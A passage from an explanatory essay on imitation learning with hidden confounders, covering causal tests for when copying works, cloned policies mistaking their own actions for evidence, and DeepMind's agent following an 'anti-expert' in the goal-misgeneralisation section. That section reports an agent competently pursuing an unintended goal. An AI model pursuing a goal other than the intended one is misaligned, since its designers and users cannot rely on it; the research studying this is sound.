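MatchingPolicy can identify corresponding parts of two objects from a new demonstration, and S1 and Dasari and Gupta's network can identify the task. None of them has to infer from the demonstration how an unfamiliar body corresponds to the robot's own. MatchingPolicy's demonstrator also has a gripper, Dasari and Gupta used the same pair of robots in training and testing, and Skild AI collected human video as part of its training data. A better test would keep the task familiar but use a demonstrator whose body was absent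 from training, such as a three-fingered robot or a dog.

Skild AI's earlier walking model, LocoFormer, adapts to controlling an unfamiliar body. It isn't given a description of that body, and adjusts as it accumulates experience of moving. But LocoFormer has access to the commands it sent, whereas a learner watching somebody else can't observe the commands that moved their body.

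## What if the expert knows or wants something different?

Suppose the woman crossing the bog walks round a patch of turf that looks dry. She may know that it is a thin crust over deep water, she may be looking for her sheep, or she may have misjudged the ground. The walker should copy her in the first case but has no reason to in the other two, and he sees the same detour in all three. Having her body and viewpoint would not help him tell which case it is.

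### Knowledge that the learner lacks

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for invisible ice. A self-driving car learns from recordings of these drivers but never receives the forecast.

Suppose the road is icy on 20 days out of 100, and the driver goes slowly on those days and fast on the rest. On ice, a slow car skids one time in 20 and a fast car skids half the time. Nobody skids on a dry road. The driver therefore skids about once in 100 days.

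The learner sees the same road every day, and the driver goes slowly on 20% of days for no visible reason. If the learner clones this behaviour, it will go slowly as often as the driver does, but on randomly chosen days. It will then go fast on 16 of the 20 icy days and skid about eight times.

The recordings are also misleading about what causes skids. Every skid in them happened at low speed, so anyone who overlooked the ice might conclude that driving slowly is dangerous. Ice is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action (driving slowly) and the outcome (skidding).

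### When copying still works

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when a learner that sees less than the expert can still earn what the expert earns. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In the example, arrows run from ice to speed, from ice to safety and from speed to safety. The test has two steps:

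1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Look for a set of things that the learner can see, and that the action does not affect, which together block every remaining path between the action and the reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if such a set exists (it may be empty), the learner can match the expert's reward by choosing each action as often as the expert did in the same visible circumstances. They also prove that if no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that any policy will match that reward.

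An expert's hidden reason for an action undermines imitation only if it also affects the outcome in some way other than through that action. Ice is such a reason. Deleting the arrow from speed to safety leaves the path speed ← ice → safety, which the learner can't block because it can't see the ice, so the test fails. Now suppose the driver instead slows down whenever a favourite song comes on. The learner can't hear the radio, but the song affects safety only through speed, so deleting the arrow leaves no path, and copying her average speeds produces as many skids as she has.

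The loss can be large. In one of the paper's examples, a driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but a drone filming from above cannot capture that light. The driver always earns the full reward of 1, while a perfect clone of the driver's visible behaviour averages 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

Observing more can also make a copier do worse. In a test based on drone recordings of motorway traffic, a car on the left brakes for the same tail light as the driver, but it also brakes in bad weather, which affects the driver's reward. If the driver does not slow down when the left-hand car brakes, the tail light was probably off, and the left-hand car probably braked because of the weather. So among recordings in which the left-hand car brakes, the driver's speed carries information about the weather, which a copier's speed would not.

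A learner that ignored the left-hand car reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards with an error of 0.002, where 0 is a perfect match. One that took the car into account had an error of 0.294.

When the test fails, the learner can sometimes still match the expert by using the frequencies in the recordings. This requires a recorded quantity through which the action has its entire effect on the reward, and a way to calculate how each action would affect that quantity. Suppose the quantity is the gap to the car ahead, and the expert keeps a safe gap on 70% of trips. If driving slowly would produce a safe gap on 90% of trips and driving fast on 50%, the learner can match the expert by driving slowly on half of its trips. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, this approach had an error of 0.063, compared with 0.190 for ordinary cloning.

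All of this assumes that the diagram is correct and that the recordings include the expert's actions. It also treats driving as a single decision. On a real journey, the wheels may slip a little on the first bend, so the learner can learn something about the ice before reaching the second.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The learner needs a memory of the episode so far to use such clues, but memory gives a cloned policy a new fault. In the recordings, the driver knew the forecast and drove fast only when the road was dry. The clone learns to associate speed with dry roads, so when it happens to be going fast itself, it treats its own speed as a sign that there is no ice.

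Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the fault with a problem from Ortega and colleagues. One of five slot machines produces a success three-quarters of the time, and the other four do so one-quarter of the time. The expert knows which machine is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

A learner that knows nothing gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Let wᵢ be its probability that machine i is the best. After pulling a machine and seeing the result, it should multiply each wᵢ by T(s'|s,a,i), the probability of that result if i is the best. The clone in effect multiplies by something else:

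π_E(a|s,i) · T(s'|s,a,i).

The extra factor is the probability that the expert would have pulled that machine. It belongs there when the expert chose the machine, as in the Bayesian updates described earlier, but not when the learner chose it at random.

| After pulling machine 1 once | Correct probability that it is the best | The clone's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 43% | 82% |
| Failure | 8% | 33% |

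Even a failure makes the clone more confident in machine 1 than it was at the start. Each further failure doubles the odds of machine 1 against any other machine, so the clone tends to keep pulling it. A more reliable expert would make this worse. If the expert never pulled a wrong machine, the clone would be certain of machine 1 after a single pull.

Vuorio and colleagues address this by inferring the hidden factor only from how the environment responds to actions. The learner first practises in the environment and trains a network to estimate the factor. Because the learner doesn't know the factor, its actions during practice carry no information about it, so the network learns to rely on the environment's responses. The learner then applies this network to the expert's recordings and clones a policy that takes the estimate as an input. During deployment, it updates the estimate after each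 step and does what the expert would do if the estimate were right.

On the slot machines, this learner closely followed the correct rule, while ordinary cloning with a memory followed the mistaken one. The new method was also tested on three simulated control tasks: a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a runner with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination. It clearly beat cloning on all three. It equalled DAgger on two and came close on the third, even though DAgger can ask the expert what to do in situations the learner has got into. GAIL, the method that rewards a learner for resembling the expert, beat cloning only on the spacecraft.

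The method assumes that the hidden factor stays the same for the whole episode, which would not be true on patchy ice. It also requires practice, in this case on icy roads. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough in theory, but only if there are infinitely many, each is infinitely long, and the expert keeps trying every action in every state, which a driver who never goes fast on ice does not do.

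### Catching up with the expert

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ask whether a learner that starts out ignorant can eventually do as well as the expert. They measure the average shortfall per step,

(1/T) · Σ (expert's reward − learner's reward),

over an episode of T steps, and ask whether it shrinks to zero as T grows. Early mistakes then cost nothing in the long run, provided the learner stops making them.

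Their theorem assumes that the hidden factor is fixed, that the learner can eventually infer what it needs to know about it from the history, and that some policy available to the learner eventually matches the expert. For methods such as DAgger, it must also be possible to recover from mistakes with only a limited loss in performance. Under these conditions, a learner trained on the consequences of its own actions can eventually match the expert. Cloning has no such guarantee, because its bound adds up every error since the start of the episode.

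After 2,000 pulls on the slot machines, the correct updating rule matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The mistaken rule sometimes matched the expert too, but in other settings it stuck with the first machine it had tried and was right only one time in five. A small change in the settings could switch it from one outcome to the other.

The arithmetic above suggests why. If the feedback were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, a failure would cut the odds of the chosen machine to about a third, and the clone would switch machines.

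The team found a similar pattern with two simulated robots that had to run at a speed they were not given. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse. The same history did not make DAgger perform worse, and eventually helped it predict the expert's actions.

A learner that eventually discovers the ice on its own may do so by sliding off a bridge. An expert on the road at the same time can prevent this. She has heard the forecast, so when she slows down, the learner has good evidence of ice. Similarly, DeepMind's agent learned to follow its expert because the expert knew the order of the spheres. But a learner that relies on an expert in this way needs the expert to be right and to want the same thing as the learner.

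### Following a bad example

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested their trained agent with an expert that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the expert and kept repeating the wrong route after the expert left.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested the same agent with several kinds of partner in worlds 32 metres across with five spheres, running each pairing with 100 random seeds. The partners included an expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. If the correct order is ABCDE, an anti-expert could go round in the order ACEBD, in which every step is wrong.

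According to the companion page to *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent did about as well as the expert when the two were paired. It kept following when paired with the anti-expert, and scored far worse than a random policy. Acting randomly or doing nothing usually earns 0 or 1. Under the game's scoring rules, a player that followed an anti-expert into 20 spheres would have a score of −18. The agent receives its latest reward as an observation, so it had enough information to notice that something was wrong.

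Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them in a way that fits a different goal from the intended one, even though its designers rewarded the right thing in training. They contrast this with an agent that lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the map when they turned its view upside down. The agent with the anti-expert still crossed rough ground and tracked its partner skilfully, and scored worse as a result. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) explains that nobody had designed the agent to behave this way.

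The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal or want anything. One could equally say that the agent acts on the mistaken belief that every partner knows the order. Like the Bayesian learner that assumed a perfect expert, the agent encountered evidence that its assumption ruled out, and its training had not favored any particular response.

### Two rules with the same score

In training, every partner knew the correct order, so the agent might have learned either of two rules. One is to follow the partner and repeat the route later. The other is to find the order that earns reward, using the partner as a guide for as long as its choices are rewarded. With a good expert, both rules lead to the same spheres and earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to reward, so it had no basis for preferring the second rule, which also requires the agent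 to keep checking on its partner.

The same ambiguity arises when a learner tries to infer what somebody wants. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. In one, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her other choice followed the same pattern. Alice dislikes stops most, but she also prefers cheaper flights and day flights. An assistant that infers she hates stops and likes expensive night flights would predict both choices equally well, but when given a new list, it books the flight she would like least.

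Including a few bad partners in training would distinguish the two rules for DeepMind's agent. Suppose a good partner's next sphere earns a reward 95% of the time and a bad partner's 5% of the time, and that one partner in ten is bad. After one penalty, the probability that the partner is bad rises from 10% to 68%, and after a second it rises to 98%. Even if only one partner in a million were bad, five penalties in a row would make it more likely than not that the partner was bad. But if no partner is ever bad, the starting probability is zero, and penalties can't raise it.

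Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives. They expect the agent to learn what to take from which expert and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues support the idea, but they tested it in CoinRun, a game without experts in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. When the coin was always at the far right in training, the agent learned to run to the right and typically ignored a coin placed halfway through the level. When the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

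This is encouraging because a little variety helped a lot. However, the researchers already knew which feature to vary, and designers who don't foresee a particular kind of bad expert won't include it in the training. Shah and colleagues also suggest that a system could keep every rule that fits its training and ask a person whenever the rules give different answers, though it might ask too often to be useful.

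An agent that can spot a bad partner also needs a better option than following it. DeepMind's best agent could not solve the task alone, so the best it could have done after giving up on an anti-expert was stand still, although even that would have saved it many points.

### Learning whom to copy

A learner that recognises an anti-expert can learn as much from it as from an expert that is always right. Five spheres form ten possible pairs, and the correct cycle uses five of them. When an anti-expert completes the lap ACEBD, it shows the learner all five wrong pairs, so the other five must make up the correct cycle.

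Borsa and colleagues' learner used its teacher in much this way when it went to the fruit the teacher didn't want. But it did not have to find out during the encounter whether that teacher shared its preferences.

*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* points out that agents may be unable to share what they know if they compete, have their own goals or belong to different institutions. The learner then can't ask them and has to judge them by what they do.

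Some simple methods don't allow for such judgement. In the simulations by Keßler and colleagues, learners that added a fixed bonus to whatever the expert did performed as well as the expert while it was present. But the bonus would be just as large if the expert were heading for something the learner should avoid.

Najar and colleagues found that people are more discriminating, at least about skill. Differences in preference are harder to handle, and researchers have studied them less. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the example of a crowd heading for a famous Italian restaurant when you want Asian food. The crowd may be well informed, but following it won't help you. According to the paper, most earlier studies gave everyone the same goal. It cites Witt and colleagues (2024) as an exception, but notes that their work does not explicitly propose how people decide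 whether watching others is worth the effort.

To make this decision, an agent in the 2025 model infers the other agent's goals and plans, estimates the value of watching, and compares it with the value of searching alone. The researchers tested the model in a treasure hunt in which each player must find a hidden object to get past a barrier.

In a made-up version of the task, a learner must find which of four wizards has an amulet, and each visit to a wizard takes four steps. Searching alone takes 2.5 visits on average, or ten steps. If the learner first watches another player for three steps, and that player is an expert whose moves reveal the right wizard, the total falls to seven. If the player is a novice, the learner has wasted three steps and needs 13 on average. Watching saves steps on average only if the player is more likely than not to be an expert. If an expert might have several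 goals and it takes six steps to tell which one they are pursuing, watching saves nothing, even when the learner is sure the player knows where the amulet is.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) tests people on problems of this kind in four experiments. In the first, the participant can watch one expert who knows where the amulets are and takes the best path to a single treasure chest. The second has three chests, so the participant has to infer the expert's goal as well as the location of the amulet.

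The third experiment adds another expert, and the participant can watch only one of them at each step, while the other stands still. Both experts know where their own amulets are, so a rule like "copy whoever knows most" doesn't help, and the participant has to consider whose next move would be more informative. In the last experiment, the players' experience varies, and a novice doesn't know which wizard has the amulet. If participants judge whom to learn from, they should no longer divide their attention equally between an expert and a novice.
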